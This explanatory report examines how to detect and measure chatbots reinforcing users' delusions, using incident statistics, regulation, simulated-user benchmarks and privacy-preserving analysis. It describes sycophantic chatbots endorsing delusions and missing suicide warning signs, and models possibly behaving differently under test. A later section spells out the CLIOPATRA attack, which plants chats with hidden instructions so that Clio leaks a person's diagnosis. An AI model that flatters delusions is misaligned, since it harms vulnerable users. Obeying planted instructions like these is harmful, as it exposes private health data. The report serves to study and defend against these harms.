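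Dai and colleagues suggest checking a subset of the reports. For the version with 600 of 1,000 reports, an administrator could pick 100 at random from those 600 and 100 at random from the other 400, then ask for transcripts. If 40 of the first sample and 90 of the second prove genuine, then an estimated 240 of the 600 reports and 360 of the 400 are genuine. Counting only genuine reports lowers the version's share from 60% to 40%, and B from 2 to 1.33.

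This removes false reports but not differences in how readily people report. To measure those, a company could ask a random sample of users of each version the same question after a long conversation, then compare their answers with the unprompted reports. This would work less well for users who still believe what the chatbot told them.

Paying for reports that turn out to be true could encourage people to report carefully, and a public summary could show them that others had the same problem. But the summary might also prompt many copycat reports, which would raise b for whichever version it mentioned.

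### When nobody knows how much people use each version

The result in the example depends on the 30% share of use, which outsiders have to guess. If the true share were 45%, B would be 1.33 and the bound with b = 1.25 would be barely above 1. At 50%, the bound would be 0.96 and there would be no apparent danger.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) use substitute measures of exposure. For self-driving cars, they use the miles driven in California, which companies have to report. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people, they use the popularity of eight software projects on the website GitHub, giving older interest less weight. They also use Google searches to estimate how much media attention inflates the incident count. Miles driven are a reasonable measure of exposure to crashes, but a software project's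 popularity is a much weaker measure of how many people used it for fraud.

The tests also have to correct for late reports. In one study, self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to reach a public database. Someone may take just as long to recover from a delusional spiral and report it, and by then the company may have replaced the model. An administrator therefore has to compare reports with each version's share of use on the date of the conversation, because using the date of the report would attribute the problem to the wrong version.

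Even with these corrections, Abraham and colleagues consider statistical models inadequate on their own and want experts to make the final judgment. This is sensible when use is measured so roughly, though experts would lack the same numbers.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to chatbots and self-harm in the United States. Raw counts were nearly useless because they included so many duplicates and general stories about the problem. In the OECD's collection of news reports, 77 entries from 2025 matched the paper's definition, but only three separate cases remained after the team removed these.

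They then estimated how many conversations involved a user seeking help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking help | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the number of harmful conversations grew while the risk per conversation fell. They express only medium confidence in this, and their simulation gives it a probability of about 59%.

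The distinction is valuable, but the drop from 60% to 33% isn't independent evidence that chatbots became safer. The estimated number of harmful conversations is the total multiplied by the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's own tests, which assumes that other companies' chatbots behaved the same way. Dividing that number by the total just returns OpenAI's test results. Those tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so the true harmful share was probably lower in both years.

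### Who has to collect or receive reports

No law described here requires an AI company to run a test like this, and existing duties mostly concern single, severe incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide or use "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. Each report can lead to an investigation, but the Act doesn't require anyone to combine or publish the reports. Its definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. A death linked to a chatbot might qualify, but a slight tendency to agree with paranoid users would be hard to describe as an incident.

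An amendment has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The reporting duty for those systems will therefore probably have little effect before then. Dai, Gradu and colleagues see the Act's provisions on complaints from individuals as an opening for systems like theirs.

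California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply to only a few developers of the most advanced AI models. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither law covers a case in which a man loses his job and marriage during a delusional spiral, or requires the reports to be public.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, addresses the problem more directly. As signed in October 2025, it requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This count will be hard to interpret without the number of users who needed a referral, and it won't include people whose delusions have nothing to do with suicide.

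In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to leading AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to treat these outputs much like security breaches, by publishing procedures for handling incidents and notifying affected users directly. The letter creates no new legal duty, but companies have some reason to take it seriously because attorneys general can sue under existing consumer protection laws.

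Notifying affected users could also improve the evidence, because a notice would reach people who don't know that anything went wrong and might prompt them to report it. But if a company sent notices about only one version, that version's users would start reporting more often than everyone else, and its share of the reports would rise even if it were no more dangerous. Outsiders could allow for this if the company published the dates of the notices and each version's share of use, which it could do without revealing anything about individual conversations.

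## Reproducing reported behavior with simulated users

Pooled reports can suggest that one version of a chatbot is more dangerous than another, but different people use the two versions. Researchers can remove that difference with a simulated user, a model or script that plays the user. They can then put every version through the same kind of conversation, repeat it as often as they like and change one thing at a time.

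### From a report to a test

Take the man whose idle question about physics grew into a theory of everything. To find out whether a chatbot tends to encourage this, researchers would proceed roughly as follows:

1. They extract a pattern that his case shares with others, such as a chatbot that praises an amateur theory and explains away doubts. The Stanford annotation codes already define many such patterns.
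2. They write a description of a user with similar beliefs and wishes, without the details that would identify him.
3. They run many long conversations with several models, starting afresh each time.
4. They score the replies. Usually another language model, called a judge, does this, and people check a sample.
5. They repeat everything with a neutral control user, who raises the same subject without the false belief. A student who wants help with a physics essay would do.

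Suppose the chatbot gushes in 40% of its replies to the man with the theory. If it gushes in only 5% of its replies to the student, something about the man's grand claims triggers the flattery. If it gushes in 38%, the chatbot flatters everyone, and the developer has a different problem to fix. The study of 19 donated chat histories included no such comparison.

Researchers also have to decide where the user's messages come from. They can replay real ones, as reporters did when they had Claude and Gemini continue Allan Brooks's conversation, but those messages stay the same whatever the chatbot replies. If a model plays the user instead, it can respond to each new reply, but the conversations then diverge, so two chatbots no longer answer exactly the same messages.

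### Spiral-Bench and the choice of character

In August 2025 the AI researcher Sam Paech released Spiral-Bench, a set of 30 conversations of 20 turns each, where a turn is one user message and the reply. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the open model Kimi-K2 plays a trusting "seeker" who may chase conspiracy theories or brainstorm wild ideas. A judge model then scores the replies. At launch, the article reported, GPT-5 and o3 scored more than 86 points for safety and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. These scores are more than a year old and describe the models of that time.

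The ranking also depended on the seeker's personality. Claude 4 Sonnet had done poorly on Spiral-Bench, but it did quite well with Tim Hua's own characters in *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025). Hua concluded that Claude was susceptible to Paech's type of character but not to his. A developer who tested only one type could easily have missed the flaw or exaggerated it.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models on 16 scenarios of 12 turns each. The simulated users had romantic, grandiose or referential delusions (seeing personal messages in unrelated events), and some expressed their beliefs only indirectly. All eight models tended to perpetuate the delusions more than they challenged them.

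### From 18 real cases to 2,160 scenarios

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) starts from 18 reported real-world cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 summarized what the chatbot had done in each case and what had happened to the person. For each case, it then wrote five variations for each of 24 combinations of age, sex and income, producing 2,160 scenarios.

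For each scenario, GPT-5 wrote the user's messages in advance, following clinical descriptions of how the condition gets worse. The team sent these messages one by one to GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Euryale, a community-made model popular for role-play. This produced 157,054 turns. GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply made harm more likely, made it less likely or did neither.

It judged 37% of the replies harmful, but that average is a poor guide to chatbots in general because it depends on which four models the team chose. GPT-5's replies helped in 86.7% of cases and Euryale's in 25.8%. Across the four models, replies were worst in the homicide and addiction scenarios and best in the depression ones.

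The test can uncover replies that miss warning signs. In the suicide scenarios, one user writes that he has put his bills on automatic payment, written down his passwords and left the deed to his house in a folder for his niece. Gemma calls this "a very practical thing to do". No word in the message would trigger a filter, but a person who had read the earlier messages would probably be alarmed.

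The models did worse at the first signs of trouble than in most later stages. Even GPT-5's replies were judged harmful 20.8% of the time in the first stage of a crisis, compared with 6.9% in the fourth. This difference would be important, since a delusion is presumably easier to interrupt early, but the judge was given a description of the scenario, including its expected ending, and the chatbot was not. When a young girl calls the chatbot her secret best friend, a friendly answer looks much worse to someone who knows that she will later threaten to smash her iPad. The judge also didn't see the earlier conversation, so it couldn't take into account any warning the chatbot had already given.

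The scripts also make the user deteriorate on schedule whatever the chatbot writes, so the test can measure bad replies but can't show that they made the user worse.

### The 810 conversations

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users that react to the model's replies. Each of its 30 characters combined one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six things a user might want, such as agreement, permission for something risky, or a close relationship with the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each character three times with each of nine models, producing 810 conversations with a median of 8 turns and a maximum of 10.

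The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), and its supplement contains the instructions for the simulated users. One character has paranoid psychosis, trusts almost nobody except the chatbot, and seeks a secret alliance with it. Another is manic, feels fantastic, and asks whether sleep and medication are necessary. The simulated user has to steer the conversation towards its aim without stating it. The supplement also includes instructions for control users.

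Judge models scored every turn from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk. Scores for concerning behavior were highest with psychotic and manic users and tended to rise as the conversation went on. Newer models were safer than older ones, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behavior and Grok 4 the highest.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the users, which may have contributed to its good result, since a model might cope unusually well with messages written in its own style. The researchers didn't report a check with a different model playing the users. They did check the judging, and scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 correlated at 0.9, so a preference for Claude among Claude judges can't explain much of the result. According to the University of Oxford, the automated scores in the published study also agreed substantially with clinicians' ratings.

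Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that fixing one kind of harm can make another worse. For example, a chatbot that becomes less affectionate to avoid dependence might also become dismissive. Their evidence for this trade-off is fairly weak. They infer it from correlations between scores, and replies that were bad in one way were mostly bad in others too. A single dimension, running from good therapeutic replies to dangerous ones, accounted for 62.4% of the variation in the scores, while the dimension that separated different kinds of harm accounted for 8.5%.

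In the published study, the researchers also replaced one concerning reply early in a conversation and let the conversation continue, and the later exchanges became safer. This experiment cannot be done on a finished chat history. Mehta and colleagues had found that a chatbot's earlier messages help predict its later ones, but a shared topic could explain some of that. Replacing the reply gives much stronger evidence that one bad reply leads to others. However, the chatbot was talking to another model, so the experiment does not show whether a real person would also have calmed down.

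Oxford cautions against reading the results as estimates of how often such exchanges happen in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to provoke them. Converting the results into such estimates would require knowing how often real users behave like each of the 30 characters.

### Scores for newer models

The most recent comparison is *DelusionEval*, the replay of donated chats that Moore and colleagues published in August 2026. The table shows the share of replies that matched three groups of annotation codes.

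| Who wrote the replies | Delusional | Romantic or otherwise personal | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |

Grok facilitated harm about as often as the original chatbots had, a remarkably bad result given that choosing the worst passages had inflated their scores. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test with a similar outcome, in which Grok and Gemini encouraged delusions while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model slowed the user down.

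Claude Opus 4.7 scored 27.0% on the personal codes, about twice as much as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a bigger model was not reliably safer. Having GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering made no statistically clear difference to its delusional replies. That is reassuring in one respect, because most people use chatbots with little or no reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company runs its mental health tests at the lowest reasoning setting for the same reason. *DelusionEval* doesn't include GPT-5.6, and the results for GPT-5.4 can't be used to judge it.

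### How many runs a test needs

Suppose a developer runs a simulated user 300 times and the chatbot never endorses the delusion. If it did so in 1% of such conversations, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. The result therefore makes rates above about 1% unlikely but is quite compatible with anything lower. In general, after n independent runs without a failure, the highest rate still compatible with the result at the 95% level is

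1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works well from about 30 runs upwards.

| Runs without a failure | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to each combination of character and model in the 810 conversations. Three clean runs with a manic user who wants permission to gamble his savings would be almost no evidence of how a model handles that situation. The study can compare models because each had 90 conversations.

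Comparing two versions takes more conversations when the flaw is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the flaw's rate from 50% to 15%, a developer needs about 25 conversations with each version. To have the same chance of detecting a drop from 2% to 1%, the developer needs about 2,300 with each version.

The formula also requires the runs to be independent. Ten replies in one conversation aren't ten independent runs, and 300 runs of one character measure the rate for that character only. The 157,054 turns that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues collected all derive from 18 incidents and GPT-5's variations on them, so adding turns would not make the test cover more kinds of people.

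A single positive test isn't enough either. In December 2023, users suspected that GPT-4 wrote less when told the month was December. A first test found the effect, but a repeat did not. The first result may have been a fluke, or the repeat may have been too small to detect a slight difference. Sycophancy is harder to measure than length, so a test of it adds a judge's errors to this uncertainty.

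A repeat test may also fail to reproduce the behavior because the company has changed the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested the same model twice in two months through OpenAI's API, the interface that programs use, and the behavior reversed completely. Anyone who publishes a test should therefore give the date, the exact model version, the prompts and all the runs, including those in which the behavior did not appear.

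### What simulated users leave out

A simulated user is given a task, so its conversations may stay more focused than those of a person in a delusional spiral. The man with the physics theory might ask about dinner, sleep for a day, or quarrel with his sister and come back angry. A model told to play a manic patient also probably writes tidier messages than someone who has been awake for three nights. The instructions in *Nature Medicine* forbid the simulated user to ask for methods of self-harm, although some of the Danish psychiatric patients had asked chatbots about such methods. Researchers could check how realistic their simulated users are by mixing simulated messages with donated ones and asking clinicians to tell them apart.

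The simulated conversations described here are also much shorter than some real ones. Most last 10 to 20 turns, while the longest donated conversation had 5,067 messages. Loading a long text before the test helps make up the difference, and Moore and colleagues found that each extra 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional replies from GPT-5.4 by about four percentage points. ChatGPT's memory is harder to copy, because a tester who invented its notes would be guessing what months of real use leave behind.

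Most tests also reach the model through the API, which leaves out the system prompt and other features of the product people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the API and through the ChatGPT website. Kimi-K2 again played the user, in 14 conversations of 20 turns for each of the four combinations, and two people graded every turn. The API and the website gave very different results, so a good score from the API may not hold for ChatGPT. On the website, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less.

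Nobody can now repeat the website half of that comparison, because OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2026. To learn what the product did to Brooks or other users in 2025, researchers have to rely on transcripts and tests from that time.

A model might also detect that it is being tested. In *DelusionEval*, privacy software replaced people's names with invented ones, sometimes including professional titles, and Moore and colleagues concede that these look odd in a casual chat. Detecting a test would probably improve a model's behavior, but it can also worsen it. In its reasoning text, one Qwen model often justified its replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play, and in one case it reasoned that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love. If a contrived user makes a model more likely to treat the conversation as fiction, the test will overstate the danger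 to real users.

Finally, studies differ in how much of the conversation they give the judge. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) gives its judge the three preceding turns, while Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave theirs none. Neither judge could detect that a chatbot had been drifting for 50 turns. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues for assessing the whole trajectory, and Kirgis and colleagues found conversations that had nearly the same average score but had developed in very different ways.

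### Misleading a perfect reasoner

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests mathematically whether only ill or careless people could fall into a delusional spiral. Its simulated user is a few lines of code that update a belief perfectly, by Bayes' rule, whenever new evidence arrives.

The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and at first she considers both answers equally likely. In the model's world they are safe. Each round has four steps:

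1. She voices an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way, like news items about a study or an allergic reaction.
3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, making it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
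4. She updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

Because 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, each message multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once she has received 12 more messages for it than against it, since 1.5¹² ≈ 130. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), chance alone would cause a spiral in at most (0.4 / 0.6)¹² ≈ 0.8% of conversations.

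The simulation ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. Spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of the simulated users ended up deluded. An early run of unlucky facts makes a user slightly more likely to voice the false opinion. The chatbot supports it, without any plan to convince her of anything, and she then voices it more often.

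False information would mislead the simulated user even without flattery, so the researchers also tested a chatbot that invented facts just as often but at random, regardless of what she had said. The random chatbot caused fewer spirals for every π above zero, and the difference between the two chatbots isolates the effect of agreement.

They then tried two remedies. The first forbids the chatbot to make anything up, so that a sycophantic reply has to use one of the two true facts. This reduced the spirals but did not eliminate them. The reason is easy to calculate. When she voices the false opinion, the chatbot can support it whenever at least one of the two facts points that way, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6² = 64%, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. When she voices the true opinion, only 16% of replies support the false one. If she is p sure of the falsehood, the chance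 that the next message strengthens it is

0.64p + 0.16(1 − p)

If the chatbot always selects facts this way, this probability exceeds one half once p passes about 71%, so true statements are then more likely to move her further from the truth than back toward it.

The second remedy is to warn the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic, so that she estimates π from its behavior as she goes along. Spirals became much rarer, but for π between 0.1 and 0.5 they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5 they declined, because a chatbot that agrees with everything is easy to recognize as sycophantic. Oddly, combining the two remedies was more dangerous for the user than the warning alone, probably because a truthful chatbot's selective truths are harder to detect than made-up claims.

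Given its assumptions, the model proves that a spiral doesn't require illness or bad reasoning. This matters to the argument over blame because a developer can't dismiss every case as a user's failure to think. But the model can't show that any actual spiral happened this way. Its probabilities are arbitrary, so the share of simulated users who become deluded doesn't predict the share of ChatGPT users who will. It also leaves out sleep, loneliness and affection for the chatbot, which figure in most of the real cases.

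Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist a chatbot's influence. This doesn't follow, because the simulated user reasons perfectly but learns about vaccines from a single chatbot and can't look anything up, ask a doctor or stop typing. Brooks reasoned far less perfectly, but putting his theory to a different chatbot convinced him it was wrong.

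An experiment could test the mechanism on people without endangering them. Two groups of volunteers could guess which of two urns colored balls are being drawn from. One group's chatbot would report draws at random, while the other's would choose, from the same draws, those that support each volunteer's latest guess. If the second group more often became certain of the wrong urn, the effect would hold for real people, at least on a question they don't care about.

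## Sharing findings without exposing the transcripts

Researchers can share conversations with simulated users without exposing anyone's relatives, employer or medical history. Real transcripts are better evidence of what happened to people, but they are full of such private details. If researchers keep the transcripts secret, everyone else has to take the findings on trust.

### Why removing names is not enough

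De-identification means removing names and other details that could reveal who wrote a transcript. Software can find most names, phone numbers and addresses, but combinations of ordinary details that identify someone are much harder to remove. Suppose the file from the brother's laptop no longer contains any names, but still shows that he is 38, works as an electrician in a town of 50,000 and has a sister who is a nurse. The town has about 300 men of his age. If one in 100 is an electrician, only three men fit the description, and the sister's job is probably enough to identify him. A history of several thousand messages can contain hundreds of such details.

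People in delusional spirals tend to spread their ideas. Brooks emailed government agencies, and others publicized their theories or tried to patent them. Anyone who received one of those emails could recognize the same phrases in a transcript, even with the names removed. Rewriting every message would prevent this, but researchers need the exact words to judge who introduced a belief and how firmly the chatbot endorsed it.

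A long chat history can reveal things the user never stated. Researchers at ETH Zurich collected more than 62,000 conversations from 668 ChatGPT users and trained a model to infer their personality traits. According to Bug's *AI može predvidjeti korisnikovu osobnost iz povijesti razgovora*, a Croatian news article, the model was at most 61% accurate and did better with longer histories. Removing names would probably leave most of the clues to personality in place, though personality doesn't identify anyone and the researchers considered the risk to individuals fairly small.

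Removing more details soon damages the evidence. A diagnosis, a week without sleep or a change of medication could identify the brother, but a psychiatrist would need these facts to judge whether he was already ill. The transcript also describes people who never agreed to have it shared. He can give permission to share his own messages, but his wife may not want strangers to read about their marriage.

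Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) borrows a strict test of anonymity from draft European guidelines. Data are anonymous only if no combination of details is unique to one person, nobody can match the data to information about that person elsewhere, and the data support no specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual. The brother's transcript would fail all three conditions even with his name removed.

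### The shared chats that search engines found

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google search results. Users had created public links to them and ticked a checkbox that let search engines list the pages. Some apparently thought they were only sharing a chat with a friend. The pages didn't show the account holder's name, but some users had typed in names or described their health and work. OpenAI soon removed the checkbox.

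By then, online archives had copied many of the shared conversations, and the Wall Street Journal could still search them for delusional claims. The checkbox was a poor form of consent because some users hadn't understood what they were choosing and nobody could fully reverse it. Researchers who study such chats can publish counts and paraphrases instead of exact quotations, which a reader might be able to use to find the archived page.

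### What the Stanford team shared and withheld

Some participants donated their logs to Moore and colleagues through a survey in which every question was optional. Others gave their logs to the Human Line Project, which removed identifying details with their consent before the researchers saw anything. The project passed on no information about age or sex. Only four of the 19 participants supplied that information, so the study can't show whether the problem affects some groups more than others.

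An intermediary who knows the user's identity can also vouch for the facts, so researchers don't need to know who the user is. Journalists had investigated some of the cases, and their reporting corroborated events that the users described in their chats.

The team withheld the full logs but published its annotation codes and the software that applies them. A hospital or a chatbot company could run the software on its own conversations and release only the counts. Those counts would need checking, because the software sometimes applies a code where human readers would not. Outsiders also can't settle a dispute about one of the original labels without seeing the message and its context.

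Even the published extracts carry some risk. The paper summarizes what happened to each participant and quotes their messages, and several participants had already appeared in the press. A reader might match a summary to a newspaper story and learn something the person had not told the reporter.

OpenAI objected that the study covered a small number of cases selected for harm and did not reflect ordinary use or its newer models, according to Newsbeast, a Greek news site that relayed a Financial Times article. The point about selection is fair, but OpenAI holds the conversations that would show ordinary use, and AI companies don't usually share them.

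### How Clio summarizes private conversations

Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024 to study Claude conversations without having people read them, and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts these answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then puts similar ones into groups, called clusters.
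3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts. One person with 500 conversations therefore can't form a cluster alone.
4. Another model looks at a sample from each cluster and writes a title and short description, again without private details.
5. A further check grades each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2.

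Clio then arranges the remaining clusters into broader categories that analysts can browse. On 19,476 invented transcripts, it assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of its results from 5,000 real conversations found no cluster containing private information. Tamkin and colleagues count even facts about a business with 15 employees as private, but they offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

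The minimum cluster size protects people with unusual stories by hiding those stories. Anthropic's study of disempowerment found severe reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, so a sample of 250,000 would contain about 190 cases. If these were spread evenly over ten subjects, each group would have 19 cases, and a minimum of 50 would hide all ten groups. More likely, the cases wouldn't form their own groups. A conversation about a man's theory of faster-than-light travel might be grouped with students' physics questions, and the cluster's description would cover only the students' questions.

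A large enough study can overcome this. The disempowerment study, which first screened out harmless conversations, found a cluster of people whom Claude had called prophets. Researchers can also ask whether Claude endorsed an implausible belief in each conversation, and count the answers instead of clustering them.

In its guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic warns that a model asked what Claude did wrong will find something wrong in every conversation, and may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic recommends always allowing the answer "nothing notable" and advises against using cluster descriptions to estimate how common a harm is. The accuracy figures in the Clio paper come from questions about the subject of a conversation, and nobody tested judgments of Claude's behavior in the same way.

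Clio's sampling also makes delusional spirals hard to study, because a single spiral may run through dozens of conversations over several months. Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study and says it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis before supporting research that follows users over time. Even if a sample included one of the brother's conversations, it would not show his slow change from curiosity to certainty.

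### An attack that extracts a diagnosis

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed how an outsider might defeat all of Clio's protections at once. The attacker knows a person's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease the person discussed with Claude.

The attacker writes 49 chats that mention the same age, sex and symptom as the target's chat, so Clio will probably group them with it. Each of the 49 also contains hidden instructions that make the first model copy the text unchanged and the second include the disease in its description. If the minimum cluster size is 50 and the target's chat joins the 49, the cluster is just large enough to be kept. The attacker then reads the disease in the published description.

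The researchers tested this on their own copy of Clio by hiding 100 invented medical chats, one at a time, among 1,000 real ones from a public collection. When Claude models ran the system, the attack named a disease for 17 of the 100 targets and was right every time. With Qwen models, it named a disease for 65 and was almost always right. Guessing from the known details alone would have been right about 22% of the time, but the attacker wouldn't have known which guesses to trust.

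The attack works less well in a larger sample. With 100,000 chats and the Claude models, it succeeded for only 2% of targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one. Anthropic also takes a small random sample from a very large number of conversations. If it sampled one in 400, an attacker would have to plant almost 20,000 chats to get 49 of them into the study, and the sample would still leave out the target's own chat 399 times out of 400.

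Anthropic considers such an attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward", partly because it publishes the dates of the sample only after the study. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance. Anthropic seems right that this attack poses little risk to most people at present. More worryingly, the final privacy check, when tested separately, flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them the best possible grade because they contained no names. A description that leaked the same details by accident would probably pass too.

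Before releasing results from its pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. They identified no one, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. They worked from the finished results, so their audit didn't test the effect of planted conversations. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will protect users better but also hide more rare cases.

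### Differential privacy

Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which Clio lacks. It adds enough randomness to a result that the result would look almost the same with or without any one conversation. A reader therefore can't learn much about that conversation from the result, however much they already know about its author.

In formal terms, let x and x′ be two collections of conversations that differ by a single conversation. A method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

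Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, one conversation can change the probability of a result by a factor of about 1.1 at most. At ε = 5, the limit is almost 150, though the actual leak may be much smaller.

In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied this to chat summaries at Google. Like Clio, their system groups similar conversations, but it adds random noise when choosing the groups' centers and measuring their sizes. For each sampled conversation, a model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and gives only the most frequent keywords to another model, which writes the summary without seeing any conversation.

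The table shows how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each value of ε is the sum of the settings for the different steps.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics preserved |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | unlimited | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the "very low" setting to 300 at the "high" setting. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics disappeared, but noise damages small groups most, so delusional spirals would be obvious candidates. The keyword list might also lack a suitable term for a new kind of harm. When a model compared summaries of individual conversations, it picked Urania's in more than 60% of cases, but this is little evidence about the topics that are missing altogether.

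It is much easier to count cases of a known flaw privately than to discover an unknown one. If a classifier found 190 conversations in which a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, a company could publish that number with noise at ε = 1. The noise would change the number by two or less about 93% of the time, so the classifier's mistakes would be a much larger source of error.

Like Urania's, this guarantee covers a single conversation. Someone who discussed the same delusion in 20 conversations gets much weaker protection, because the effective ε is up to 20 times as large. For a simple count, the company can solve this by counting each affected user once. Liu and colleagues regard protecting a user's whole history in summaries as an open problem.

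Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania. At ε = 25, the attack's guesses about diseases were right 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 100% for Clio in the same test. They concede that this setting would normally be too weak for real use. Kairouz helped develop Urania, so he has an interest in showing it works better, but the comparison is consistent with the mathematics.

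*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google has since used Urania on real requests to Nano Banana, its image generator. The study looks for broad trends, which remain clear despite the noise. Differential privacy limits only what readers can learn from the published results. Google still has every conversation, and anyone who broke into its servers would have them too.

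### What companies have let outsiders see

Anthropic believes its pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Stanford studied how people work with Claude, Oxford how they feel while using it, and METR how much time it saves programmers. None of the three teams studied delusions.

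Anthropic ran the queries for the teams, helped them phrase their questions, and reviewed every cluster description before handing it over. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mostly because they described ways around Claude's safeguards. It also dropped one of Oxford's questions because the wording had probably produced misleading results. Anthropic gave the teams its reasons and published the data they received. But it had chosen groups it already knew and trusted, and a regulator checking the company's claims would want to choose its own auditors.

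OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the research organization Transluce de-identified templates of users' messages for a test of dozens of chatbots in over 50,000 simulated conversations, according to RBC-Ukraine, which relayed an Axios report from September 2026. The templates should make simulated users more realistic, but they don't show how the chatbot replied to the real users or how many users write such messages.

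Neither arrangement lets an outside clinician read a real conversation. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized records of harmful events with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. In a typical repository, approved researchers analyze the data on a controlled system that prevents copying, and staff check any result before releasing it. Health services and statistical offices have long used such systems for medical and census records.

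Moore and colleagues also want the repositories to include borderline cases, where someone's use looked worrying but no one reported harm. These cases would supply much of the comparison group their own study lacked. However, a company would probably find them with its own classifier, so the repository should also hold a random sample of other conversations. Otherwise, outsiders couldn't estimate how many the classifier had missed.

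| Method | What leaves the owner's hands | Who has to be trustworthy | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated logs | Messages without names | The intermediary and the researchers | The user's background; public checks of the labels |
| Published codes and software | Counts | Whoever runs the software | Wording and context |
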